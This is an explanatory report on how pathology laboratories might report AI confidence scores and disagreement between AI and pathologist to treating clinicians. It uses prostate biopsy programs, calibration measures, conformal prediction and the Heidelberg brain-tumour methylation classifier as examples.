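# Reporting AI confidence scores and AI–pathologist disagreement to clinicians

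## How an AI output reaches the clinician who acts on it

Pathologists diagnose disease from samples of tissue and cells. A pathologist examines a thin, stained slice of tissue and writes a report, which a surgeon, an oncologist or a family doctor uses to treat the patient, usually without having seen the slice. Many laboratories now scan their slides and read them on a screen. Software can analyse these images too, and several companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) programs that pick out suspicious tissue and grade tumours. Sometimes a program's score is close to the cut-off, or its answer differs from the pathologist's. A laboratory that uses such a program has to decide whether to tell the doctor who receives the report when either happens.

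Prostate cancer is a good running example because many of these programs are already sold for it. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments and technologies to adopt, is appraising eight of them. According to NICE's *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), 25 of 27 pathology networks have begun digital reporting, but only about 51 hospital trusts report more than half of their cases that way. The pathologist Mirza notes in *The Third Reader* (2026) that most laboratories in the United States still make the primary diagnosis from glass slides.

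### From the slide to the treatment

A man with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, normally has an MRI scan before any biopsy. If the scan looks suspicious enough, a urologist takes needle cores from six to eight sites in the gland and up to four from any visible lesion. A typical case has 12–18 cores, according to *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*. Laboratory staff fix the cores in formalin, embed them in wax, slice them, stain the slices with haematoxylin and eosin (the two dyes used in routine microscopy) and load the slides into a scanner.

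The AI program then processes the images, often before anyone has opened the case. Its confidence could first appear on the pathologist's screen, as a score beside the slide or a coloured map over the tissue. Disagreement also becomes visible here, provided the pathologist has already formed an opinion.

A pathologist in doubt can ask a colleague or order immunohistochemistry, a stain in which antibodies pick out particular proteins. The colleague may also learn that the pathologist and the AI disagreed. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes Articulate Pro, a study that introduced the program Paige Prostate at three English hospitals. The second pathologist in that study knew both the first pathologist's opinion and the program's output. There is little time for these checks, because the Royal College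 of Pathologists expects laboratories to authorise 80% of cases within seven calendar days of the biopsy.

The pathologist then formally authorises the report, a step called sign-out. The report gives the type of cancer, the number of cores that contain it, the longest stretch of tumour and the grade, among other things. If it also includes a confidence score or a note of disagreement, the treating clinician reads that without having the slide. The patient receives the report too, and often sees it first. Mirza cites one large American cancer centre where patients opened three quarters of their results before the clinician who had ordered them.

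In Britain, a multidisciplinary team of urologists, oncologists, pathologists and others then discusses the case and agrees which treatments to offer. At this meeting a pathologist can raise a doubt, answer questions about it and show the image. The patient and the treating clinician make the final choice later in clinic, where the written report may be the only remaining record of the discussion about the tissue.

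### Two readers, and some terms

Suppose a program marks a small focus on one core and gives it a confidence score of 0.64. The pathologist, who reads the images herself, can enlarge the spot, compare it with the neighbouring glands and stain another slice. For one such program, Galen Second Read from Ibex Medical Analytics, the clearance file from the US medical device regulator (FDA, 2025) lists three possible responses to a flag, all of which require access to the tissue: she can confirm it and change the diagnosis from benign to malignant, reject it, or seek more information by the laboratory's usual means.

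A urologist who reads "0.64" in a report can trust it, discount it or telephone the laboratory. He can also respond to the uncertainty by ordering an earlier PSA test or another biopsy, but he cannot check in his clinic whether the program was right about that focus. Digital slides help a little because he can now open the same file on his own screen, but he lacks the training to read it. Experiments on image readers, who make up most of the participants in this research, therefore cannot settle what to tell treating clinicians, because a display that prompts a pathologist to re-examine a slide may not help someone who cannot read one.

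The following terms recur throughout.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Any number or label that a model gives for how sure it is of one output | The program attaches 0.92 to "suspicious" on one slide |
| Discordance | A difference between the AI output and the pathologist's assessment of the same case, under a stated rule | The pathologist assigns Grade Group 2, the program Grade Group 3 |
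| Second read | The pathologist reaches a diagnosis first and sees the AI output afterwards | She records "benign", then opens the AI result and finds a marked focus |
| Concurrent read | The AI output is available while the pathologist examines the case | Coloured overlays are on the slide from her first look |
| Over-reliance | Accepting AI advice that is wrong, including when one would have been right without it | She passes over a small tumour because the program did not flag it |
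| Under-reliance | Rejecting AI advice that is right | She dismisses a flag as a false alarm, and the focus is cancer |

A confidence score is not necessarily a probability. Findings scored 0.9 are correct about nine times in ten only if the score is well calibrated, and a clinician cannot tell that from the score alone.

How often the AI and the pathologist disagree depends on the rule for counting disagreements as much as on their readings. Articulate Pro compared the highest grade the pathologist found anywhere in the case with the highest grade the program found. It did not count a difference between Grade Groups 4 and 5, because that difference seldom changes the immediate treatment. Pathologists could also disregard a flag on one core if another core already contained definite cancer. A laboratory that compared the readings core by core would report far more disagreement from the same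 slides.

Even when pathologists read a slide before seeing the AI output, the AI can influence their first opinion. One pathologist in the study saw a tiny focus that turned out to be cancer. The pathologist thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain, but waited for the program's output, expecting it to flag the spot.

### Why one step of grade can change the treatment

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the architecture of its glands, on a scale of patterns from 1 (close to normal) to 5 (very abnormal). The Gleason score adds the most common pattern in the biopsy to the highest other pattern, and cancers found on biopsy score between 6 and 10. Grade Groups sort these scores into five steps, which *Artificial Intelligence in Uropathology* sets out as follows:

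- Grade Group 1: 3 + 3 = 6
- Grade Group 2: 3 + 4 = 7
- Grade Group 3: 4 + 3 = 7
- Grade Group 4: any total of 8
- Grade Group 5: a total of 9 or 10

Groups 2 and 3 both have a total of 7 and differ only in which pattern takes up more of the tumour. A tumour with nearly equal shares could be placed in either group, and Browning and colleagues give this borderline as an example of what pathologists ask each other about. Pathologists disagree on grades even without software. The same paper cites kappa values (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement) of 0.4–0.5 among general pathologists and 0.6–0.7 among specialists in urological pathology. A disagreement between a program and a pathologist therefore does not necessarily mean that either is wrong.

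The grade matters to the patient chiefly because it helps determine whether active surveillance is suitable, in which doctors monitor a localised cancer to delay or avoid surgery and radiotherapy. Urologists generally manage Grade Group 1 this way, but guidance for higher grades is less uniform. British guidelines use Cambridge Prognostic Groups, which combine the grade with PSA level and tumour stage. According to the charity Prostate Cancer UK, NICE recommends surveillance for the lowest of these groups and lists it alongside surgery and radiotherapy for the next, while Getting It Right First Time, an NHS improvement programme, recommends it for both.

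A Grade Group of 3 or higher usually rules out active surveillance. In *Value of a confirmatory re‐biopsy*, a study of 40 men with early prostate cancer, five men were no longer suitable for surveillance after a second biopsy showed Grade Group 3 or higher. However, NICE's guideline keeps surveillance as an option for some men at higher risk who choose not to have immediate treatment, and the team at the Norwegian hospital in *Transition to targeted transperineal prostate biopsies does not impact progression* weighs a rise in Grade Group alongside other criteria for each man. NICE decided in August 2025 to revise its surveillance protocol, so the thresholds may change again.

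In Articulate Pro, a pathologist had assigned one patient Grade Group 3, but the program gave 2 and a second opinion agreed with the program. The man then had the option of surveillance, which he would not otherwise have had, but he chose hormones and radiotherapy. Another man's grade rose from Grade Group 2 to 3 after the check; his team did not offer surveillance, and he had his prostate removed. Only five of the 386 patients had such changes, including changes from a benign diagnosis.

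### What the programs show

Paige Prostate Detect, which in 2021 became the first AI program of its kind to receive FDA authorisation, gives pathologists very little information about its certainty. Its neural network computes a value for each slide, the software compares that value with a fixed threshold, and the pathologist sees either "suspicious" or "not suspicious". A slide just over the threshold gets the same label as one far above it. On a suspicious slide, a single mark shows the location with the highest probability of cancer. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics republishes, requires the pathologist to settle on a diagnosis before activating the program, so in the US it is intended as a second read. In the last phase of Articulate Pro, by contrast, English pathologists could open the output whenever they liked.

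Galen Second Read, which examines cases a pathologist has already called benign, shows more, but only for the slides it flags. For each of these, the pathologist gets a score for the likelihood of cancer and a heatmap that colours the tissue most likely to contain it. Unflagged slides get no score, so the pathologist cannot tell whether one fell just below the threshold or far below it. The program also gives no score when a slide holds too little tissue or too much of the tissue is out of focus.

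Grading programs display percentages that a newcomer can easily mistake for confidence scores. Paige Prostate Grade and Quantify, a companion to Detect, calculates how much of the tissue is tumour and what share of the tumour belongs to each Gleason pattern. Deep Bio's DeepDx Prostate colours the patterns on the image and can recalculate its measurements as the pathologist adds annotations. A result of "70% pattern 4" means that the program measured 70% of the tumour as pattern 4. It doesn't indicate how confident the program is, and the figure can be quite uncertain even when it is displayed to the nearest per cent.

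NICE's comparison of the eight programs covers detection, grading, extra features and computing needs, but has no column for confidence. NICE says only that transparency of outputs "may be a desirable feature". It counts easy transfer of a program's data into the pathologist's report as a benefit, and two of the eight programs, AIRAProstate and Qai Prostate Grade, create reports automatically. An AI figure could reach a treating clinician this way without anyone having decided that it should.

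ArteraAI Prostate is a different sort of product because its numbers are for the physician who chooses the treatment. Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate* describes 10-year risk estimates for distant metastasis and for death from prostate cancer. An expert from the Royal College of Pathologists, quoted in NICE's *Response to stakeholder organisation comments on the draft remit and draft scope* (2026), says the program also sorts patients into low, intermediate and high risk. NICE left it out of the appraisal because it considered risk profiling a separate decision question. The program's maker objected that the same tissue features serve both diagnosis and prognosis. A 10-year risk of 12%, for example, would be the test result, and the model's confidence in that estimate would be a separate number.

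### The dispute over telling the treating clinician

The argument for disclosure is that clinicians base treatment on the report. A urologist who reads "Grade Group 2" and offers surveillance may be relying on a close call. If the laboratory knows that the program put the same tumour in Grade Group 3 and leaves this out, the report seems more certain than the evidence justifies, and the patient bears the risk. Pathologists already report uncertainty when they use the term atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) for a small area that is suspicious but not conclusive, and clinicians act on it. One man in Articulate Pro, whose diagnosis changed from benign to ASAP, will now be more likely to have another biopsy if his PSA rises.

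Opponents can accept all of that and still object to reporting the number. ASAP is a conclusion the pathologist reached by examining the tissue, and urologists know what to do next. A bare "0.64" or "AI disagrees" gives no such conclusion and leaves the pathologist's job to someone who cannot do it. The FDA's file on Galen Second Read leaves the final diagnosis to the pathologist, and NICE rules out any final decision without a pathologist's oversight. Neither provision forbids a laboratory from mentioning the disagreement afterwards. But mentioning it too early is dangerous, as the case of the man who lost the option of surveillance illustrates. His pathologist had chosen Grade Group 2, the program gave 4, and the second opinion was 3. A report with the first two grades would have offered his urologist a choice between two answers that the laboratory later dropped.

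The two positions differ most over unresolved disagreements. If a stain has settled the disagreement, the urologist loses little by not hearing about it. If the case is still on the border between Grade Groups 2 and 3 after a second opinion, the diagnosis itself is uncertain, and even someone sceptical of AI scores would have reason to want the pathologist to describe that uncertainty in the report in their own words.

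## Checking that a confidence score means what it appears to say

Before a laboratory decides who should see a score, it has to know what the score measures, and programs calculate confidence in several ways.

### Where scores come from

A neural network that classifies slides produces one raw number for each possible diagnosis. Most confidence scores start from softmax, a formula that turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. For a biopsy of the larynx, the output might be 0.04 for benign tissue, 0.06 for low-grade dysplasia (mildly abnormal cells that may become cancer), 0.55 for high-grade dysplasia and 0.35 for carcinoma.

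These values look like probabilities, but the formula guarantees only that they add up to 1. Deep learning models are often overconfident, as Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*. Softmax also assigns no value to a diagnosis the developers did not include. If this patient had a lymphoma, the network would still divide a total of 1 among the same four answers.

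Other scores come from comparing several predictions for the same slide. A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times and switches off random parts of it on each run. The less the predictions vary, the higher the score. Predictions can agree and still be wrong, because networks trained on the same slides can all make the same mistake.

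Language models that accept images can also include a confidence phrase in their answers, such as "90% sure" or "highly likely". They generate this phrase the same way as the rest of the answer, by predicting which words should come next, and it may not match how often the model is right. To find out, a laboratory has to collect the cases marked "highly likely" and count how many the model got right.

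Some scores are even less like probabilities. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) train an extra network to rebuild a patient's data from the compressed version that the model uses, and they treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of uncertainty. In their lung cancer screening example, a wrong prediction had an uncertainty score of 0.916. That score is a weighted reconstruction error, not a 91.6% chance that the model was wrong.

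### A gap that looks like a probability

In *Simple and Efficient Confidence Score for Grading Whole Slide Images*, Lubrano, Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues (2023) built a score for head and neck biopsies from the gap between the two top-ranked diagnoses. A panel of pathologists had rated the severity of each possible mistake from 0 to 1: 0.1 for calling low-grade dysplasia benign, 0.3 for calling a carcinoma high-grade dysplasia, and 1.0 for calling a carcinoma benign. The network is trained on these ratings to estimate how severe a mistake each of the four diagnoses would be for a given slide, rather than how probable each diagnosis is. The program picks the diagnosis with the lowest estimate. To calculate the confidence score, it reverses the sign of the four estimates so that the lowest ranks highest, applies softmax, and subtracts the second-highest value from the highest.

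For the larynx biopsy above, the gap between 0.55 and 0.35 is 0.20. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) gave eight pathologists a version of the tool that showed this gap as a percentage, so this biopsy would get "20%". A reader could easily take that to mean that high-grade dysplasia has a one in five chance of being right. If the softmax values were calibrated, the chance would be 55%.

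The reader also cannot work out the individual scores from the gap. With four possible diagnoses, a 20-point gap could come from scores of 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0, or from 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20.

The gap is still useful for sorting slides. Lubrano and colleagues divided a test set of 128 slides at the median score and measured how well the program separated classes in each half, using AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.941 in the high-confidence half and 0.770 in the low-confidence half. A deep ensemble did nearly as well, with 0.928 and 0.790, but Monte Carlo dropout separated the slides poorly, with 0.884 and 0.842. Scores also tended to be lower on slides where two pathologists had initially disagreed.

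A laboratory could use a score like this to choose slides for a second look without knowing what any particular percentage means. *Tailored for Real-World*, an older study of skin biopsies, found that its program was right on 78% of all cases but on up to 98% of those that met a confidence criterion.

None of these results shows that the percentages are correct, and a "high confidence" label does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. The version that Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues tested wrongly called three high-grade dysplasias carcinoma, two of them with a high-confidence label.

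### Measuring calibration

A laboratory can check whether a program is right as often as its scores imply by grouping cases by score and drawing a reliability diagram. The diagram plots each group's average score on the horizontal axis and the proportion correct on the vertical axis. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the program is overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from that diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here is the calculation for 1,000 invented slides:

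| Slides | Mean score | Correct | Proportion correct | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 440 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.035 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 120 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |

The ECE is 0.035 + 0.015 = 0.05, so the scores are off by five percentage points on average. The error is largest in the group that readers are most likely to trust. At a score of 0.95, the program should have made 25 mistakes in 500 slides, but it made 60.

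A low ECE does not make a score useful. The program in the table was right on 785 of the 1,000 slides. If it displayed 0.785 on every slide, its ECE would be zero, but the score would no longer help anyone tell a safe diagnosis from a doubtful one.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A confidence score of 0.95 gives a squared difference of 0.0025 if the answer is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong, so a lower Brier score is better. If every slide had the mean score of its group, the program in the table would have a Brier score of about 0.160, compared with 0.169 for the one that always displays 0.785. ECE and the Brier score can also rank models differently in real data. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) compares models on images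 of the retina, and the one with the lowest ECE had the worst Brier score. A laboratory should therefore ask a vendor for both measures and the reliability diagram.

### Correcting the scores

If a program is overconfident throughout, temperature scaling can often correct much of the error without retraining the network. It works as follows:

1. The developer or laboratory collects slides with known diagnoses that the network did not see in training.
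2. For each slide, it divides all the raw numbers by the same positive value, the temperature T, and applies softmax again.
3. It tries different values of T and keeps the one that gives the known diagnoses the highest probabilities overall. (Formally, it minimises the average negative logarithm of those probabilities.)
4. It uses that T for every new slide.

Suppose the raw numbers are 3 for high-grade dysplasia, 2 for carcinoma and 0 for each of the other two diagnoses. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.68, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.03. With T = 2, the raw numbers become 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.49, 0.30, 0.11 and 0.11. Dividing every raw number by the same positive value doesn't change their order, and softmax always gives a larger number a larger probability. The program's diagnoses, and therefore its accuracy, stay the same.

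A gap-based score does change, from 43% to 19% in this example. A laboratory that uses a fixed cut-off to separate "high" from "low" confidence would therefore have to reset the cut-off.

Temperature scaling also applies the same temperature to every slide. If the scores in the table above came from a program with two possible answers, a temperature of 1.3 would turn 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 into about 0.91, 0.74 and 0.58. The ECE would fall from 0.05 to about 0.02, but the scores in the lowest group, which were correct before, would now be slightly too low.

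### Why a good score can fail in another laboratory

Even a perfectly calibrated score depends on how common the disease is among the slides. For example, a laboratory might have 1,000 slides, half of which contain cancer. The program gives 100 slides a 0.90 probability of cancer, and 90 of them contain it. The score therefore appears on 90 of the 500 cancer slides (18%) and 10 of the 500 benign slides (2%), so it is nine times as common on cancer slides (a likelihood ratio of 9).

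Now suppose a second laboratory installs the same program, but only 10% of its slides contain cancer. Of 1,000 slides, 18% of the 100 with cancer (18 slides) get a score of 0.90, and so do 2% of the 900 benign ones (also 18 slides). The screen still shows 0.90 for these 36 slides, but only half of them contain cancer.

Bayes' rule gives the same result by multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio, which is 9 in both laboratories. In the first laboratory, the odds before the test are 1 to 1, and 1 × 9 gives 9 to 1, or 90%. In the second, they are 1 to 9, and 1/9 × 9 gives 1 to 1, or 50%.

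This calculation assumes that the two laboratories differ only in the proportion of slides that show cancer. Cancer slides must produce the same spread of scores in both laboratories, and so must benign slides. If they do, the second laboratory can correct the score using its own prevalence. The assumption fails if the second laboratory sees smaller tumours or more benign tissue that resembles cancer.

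A recent program for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, shows how large the effect could be. *Multi-institutional grading of Barrett's esophagus dysplasia without stain normalization* (2026) reports a test of the program on 130 slides, 82 of which showed dysplasia. The program flagged 80 of these and 9 of the other 48, so 90% of its flags were right. At the same error rates, only about 37% of flags would be right in a laboratory where 10% of slides show dysplasia.

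Scanners can also break the assumption, because they change the image. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, report that a network represents the same tissue differently when different scanners digitise it. Across five scanners, their correction reduced the average distance between these internal representations by 16.3–38.5%. They call this calibration, but in a different sense from the calibration of confidence scores, and matching representations do not prove that predictions scored 0.90 are right nine times in ten. A laboratory that sees "calibration" in a vendor's brochure should ask which meaning the vendor intends.

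### Giving a set of diagnoses instead of a score

Conformal prediction replaces the single diagnosis and its score with a set of possible diagnoses. The user decides how often the set may leave out the correct one, say 10% of the time, and uses slides with known diagnoses to set the threshold for including a diagnosis.

In the simplest method, the laboratory takes 99 such slides and, for each one, subtracts from 1 the probability that the program gave to the correct diagnosis. It sorts the results from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that result is 0.70, the set for any new slide contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30.

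The set for the larynx biopsy, which scored 0.55 for high-grade dysplasia and 0.35 for carcinoma, would contain both diagnoses. The set for a slide that scored 0.92 for carcinoma would contain only carcinoma. If no diagnosis reached 0.30, the set would be empty.

The attraction is a mathematical guarantee that, in the long run, at least 90% of the sets contain the correct diagnosis. This holds even for a poor program, though it has to produce larger sets. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found this pattern in cancer classification models with high ECE and Brier scores. The guarantee requires new slides to resemble the calibration slides, as if the two groups had been made by randomly splitting a single collection.

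Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied conformal prediction to prostate biopsies in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. On 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training slides, the program alone made 14 errors in detecting cancer. With conformal prediction at a 99.9% confidence level, it made one error and flagged for a pathologist 175 biopsies (22%) that it could not classify as either benign or cancer. One error in 794 is consistent with the 0.1% error rate implied by that confidence level, but the sample is too small to confirm it, and the true rate could be as high as about 0.7%.

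Grading was much harder. At 80% confidence, only 37% of the cancers got a single, correct grade, and 43% got a set of more than one grade, typically two. A set of "Grade Group 2 or 3", for example, would mark the familiar borderline between those grades.

The guarantee failed on images from a different scanner or laboratory. Olsson and colleagues scanned 449 slides on two scanners. When they trained the program only on images from one scanner and tested it on images from the other, the error rate exceeded the guaranteed rate at every level they tried. The sets were also not valid on images from two outside laboratories.

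Later work suggests that the sets may be less useful than they seem, even when the guarantee holds. Olsson and colleagues had compared their sets with the opinions of 23 specialists on 87 biopsies, and at 80% confidence the sets covered 83% of the individual votes. They took this as evidence that the program's uncertainty resembled the disagreement among experts. But a large set can cover most votes even if some of its grades are implausible. Hagos and colleagues checked for superfluous labels as well as coverage, using small image areas from cervical smears that four experts had each labelled. The sets often included diagnoses that the experts had not chosen, and the usual coverage tests made the methods look better than they were.

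### What average coverage leaves out

In conformal prediction, "90% confidence" means that about 90% of all the answer sets a program produces should contain the correct answer, but a treating clinician who reads it beside a single diagnosis will probably take it to apply to that patient. Suppose a program that separates benign tissue from cancer produces 1,000 sets. In 400 it lists both answers, so these sets cannot be wrong. In the other 600 it lists one answer, which is right 500 times. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 sets contain the correct answer, but when the program lists a single answer, it is right only 83% of the time.

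For this reason, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, object to studies that treat single-answer sets as especially reliable, citing Olsson and colleagues as an example. Olsson's single answers were very accurate for detecting cancer, with 618 correct and at most one wrong. But this result came from one program on one set of slides, and the guarantee did not cover the accuracy of single answers.

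The average can also hide poor coverage in some groups of patients. Mehrtens and colleagues describe a hypothetical skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. The sets could include the correct diagnosis for 92% of white patients and only 62% of black patients and still reach 90% overall. In their experiment on seven skin conditions, the sets included the correct diagnosis more often than the target rate for harmless moles and less often for melanoma. Calibrating each diagnosis separately, as Olsson and colleagues did, fixes the differences between diagnoses but requires enough examples of each. The resulting rate still applies to a group, not to an individual patient.

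In theory, the guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, but only as an average over many such sets, so a laboratory that calibrates only once may get coverage below the target. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on images of colon tissue with a target of 90%. When they calibrated with only 10 images, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, and a laboratory using 10 images could not tell whether its own set was one of these. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared.

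### Checks before a laboratory shows a score

A laboratory should test the score on its own recent cases, taken in order of arrival, so that the mix of diagnoses matches its daily work. It needs enough cases to tell poor calibration from chance. Even if a score of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated, a laboratory that checks 20 slides with that score will find 16 or fewer correct about 13% of the time. Several cores from one man also provide less information than the same number from different men, because they share a tumour and a staining run. If the laboratory uses some of its cases to choose a temperature or a conformal threshold, it has to test the result on different cases.

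The laboratory should repeat the check for each scanner, ideally by scanning the same slides on every machine, as Olsson and colleagues did. When Mehrtens and colleagues tested a program on lymph node images from hospitals outside its training data, coverage fell short, and recalibrating with 1,000 images from those hospitals restored it. Many laboratories could assemble 1,000 small image areas, but collecting 1,000 whole biopsies with reliable diagnoses would take much longer.

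Subgroups need their own reliability diagrams because opposite errors can cancel out. If a score of 0.80 is right 90% of the time on large surgical specimens and 70% of the time on an equal number of small biopsies, the combined figure is 80% and these scores add nothing to the ECE. Age, ethnicity and specimen type are sensible ways to divide the data, but each division leaves fewer cases per group. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions that compares patient groups, used only about 500 images for calibration. Few of those would show a rare diagnosis in a small group.

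For rare diagnoses, most laboratories will never have enough cases to measure calibration. They can still run the program on archived examples and look for wrong answers with high scores. Olsson and colleagues assembled 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, including benign growths that resemble cancer. The program alone got 44 wrong. Conformal prediction reduced the errors to 3, but only by flagging 80% of the biopsies for a pathologist. Two of the 3 errors were among six examples of Cowper's glands, a normal structure that can look like cancer. The collection contained only three small-cell cancers, too few to estimate an error rate. If the pathologist suspects a diagnosis this rare, withholding the score is safest.

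The reference diagnosis is the hardest part to check, because "correct" usually means that the program agreed with a pathologist. Suppose ten pathologists examine a set of similar borderline slides, and on each slide six choose high-grade dysplasia and four choose carcinoma. The program gives high-grade dysplasia a score of 0.60 on every slide. If the laboratory treats the majority opinion as the truth, the program is right every time and its score is far too low. If the laboratory instead compares the program with one pathologist chosen at random for each slide, the program is right 60% of the time, which matches its score exactly.

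Many studies reduce this problem by settling on one answer or leaving out difficult cases. The Paris group that built the laryngeal tool had two experts discuss each slide they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Hagos and colleagues kept only the image areas on which at least two experts agreed, 5,913 of 7,119. Both are reasonable ways to train and test a program, but a laboratory that copies them should also keep the original opinions. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a score of 0.60 reflects a weakness in the program or a slide on which pathologists would split six to four.

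## What laboratories put in reports now, and what the rules require

Nobody seems to have counted how many signed pathology reports name an AI program, give its result or include its score. Laboratories' published accounts of their AI tools mostly cover installation, accuracy and speed, and seldom reproduce the report sent to the treating clinician. But hospitals in Antwerp and Galveston have described where the program's output goes.

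### Antwerp and Galveston

*Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* (Deman, Broeckx and colleagues, 2025) describes how a laboratory in Antwerp connected Ibex's prostate program to its reporting system. The program fills in part of a structured report. The pathologist reviews the slide and the heatmap, then corrects and validates the entries. The laboratory's system builds the report from this data and sends it to the patient's health record. The paper mentions no label that would tell a urologist whether a tumour measurement in the report is the program's figure, accepted by the pathologist, or the pathologist's own.

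The program also rates the likelihood of cancer as high, medium or low. The laboratory showed pathologists these ratings beside their own reports to help them learn how the program behaves. Patients can learn from the laboratory's website and the hospital's general terms that the laboratory uses AI, but not whether it affected their own diagnosis.

AI can also change what a report contains without being mentioned in it. After the first three months with the program, Antwerp's pathologists averaged 2.13 extra stains per prostate case, down from 2.89 in the same months of the previous year. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the program caused the drop. But pathologists usually list the stains they relied on, so if a reassuring AI result replaces a stain, the clinician sees less of the evidence.

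At the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston, pathologists see the same three ratings. They open the heatmap in a separate window because the hospital has not yet connected the program to Epic, its health record system. In *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025), the department's head calls the program a "second look" that pathologists can overrule. One of his colleagues also uses it to decide which slides to open first. The program sorts the slides overnight, and in the morning she opens only those rated medium or high, so that she can order any stains they need before the deadline. She reads every slide later. It would be wrong for her to write "AI used as a second read" in her report, and a clinician could not tell from "AI-assisted" whether she had formed an opinion before seeing the rating.

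### A machine-learning score that pathologists already use

The closest precedent comes from brain tumours. Pathologists in many countries use a classifier developed in Heidelberg that identifies these tumours from DNA methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags that helps control which genes a cell uses. Tumours largely keep the pattern of the cell they grew from, so software can compare a new tumour with a reference collection. Capper, Stichel and colleagues (2018), in *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics*, explain how their hospital used it on more than 2,000 cases. The version they used, which recognised 82 types of tumour and nine kinds of non-tumour tissue, produced a score in four steps:

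1. The laboratory extracts DNA from a part of the sample where, ideally, at least 70% of the cells are tumour cells.
2. A chip measures methylation at several hundred thousand places in the DNA, of which the classifier uses 10,000.
3. A random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, votes on the class. A second statistical model converts the votes into calibrated scores that add up to 1 across all 91 classes.
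4. The software adds up the scores of closely related classes to give a family score.

Capper and colleagues give the example of a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, that scores 0.60 for one glioblastoma subclass and 0.20, 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 for five others. No single score reaches the usual threshold of 0.9, but the six add up to 0.93, so the pathologist can accept the diagnosis of glioblastoma. A prostate program with calibrated probabilities could add up those for neighbouring Grade Groups in the same way.

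### Where to draw the line

The threshold of 0.9 is a compromise between two cut-offs. On the reference tumours, 0.84 gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity by the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), and 0.96 gave the highest specificity. Capper and colleagues chose 0.9 after trying the classifier on other cases. They set a lower cut-off of 0.5 for naming a subclass within a family, and they describe that figure as arbitrary.

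Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification*, kept the 0.9 threshold for version 12.8 of the classifier, which sorts tumours into 184 subclasses. In cross-validation, the classifier was right about the subclass 95% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.028. They interpret this score as evidence of excellent calibration, although it also reflects accuracy. By the Youden index, no subclass needed a threshold above 0.77. They still recommend 0.9 at family level, partly because it is easy to communicate in clinical practice. With that threshold, the classifier will probably withhold some correct answers.

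Laboratories don't all treat the same score alike. Suppose a tumour scores 0.87:

- Capper and colleagues would probably accept the classification if nothing else spoke strongly against it.
- *Methylation array profiling of adult brain tumours*, a study from a single large centre, included every result of 0.84 or higher in its analysis.
- *DNA methylation as a diagnostic tool* describes anything between 0.3 and 0.9 as indeterminate.
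- *SNUH methylation classifier for CNS tumors*, from a team in Seoul, puts it in a middle band that runs from 0.5 to 0.9.

An oncologist who received only "0.87" could not tell which of these rules the laboratory had applied. *Methylation Profiling in Diffuse Gliomas* objects to a strict cut-off of either 0.84 or 0.9, because a strict cut-off implies that any lower result is useless.

Scores below the cutoff are common, especially in small samples. In *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours*, 78% of 240 childhood tumours scored at least 0.84. In *Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches in a glioma-enriched FFPE stereotaxic biopsy*, about 62% of 232 needle samples, mostly from gliomas, reached that score with the same version of the classifier. The different mix of tumours may explain part of the gap, but needle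 samples can also contain a lot of normal brain, which dilutes the tumour's signal and lowers its score.

### What the report says when the score is low or the microscope disagrees

When a score is low, the Heidelberg pathologists look for the cause. If the sample contains few tumour cells, they may accept a lower score. If tumour cells are plentiful, they generally discard scores below 0.5 and look for other evidence when the score is between 0.5 and 0.84. For example, if the score were 0.75 for pleomorphic xanthoastrocytoma (PXA), a rare tumour that often carries a mutation in the BRAF gene, they would test for that mutation.

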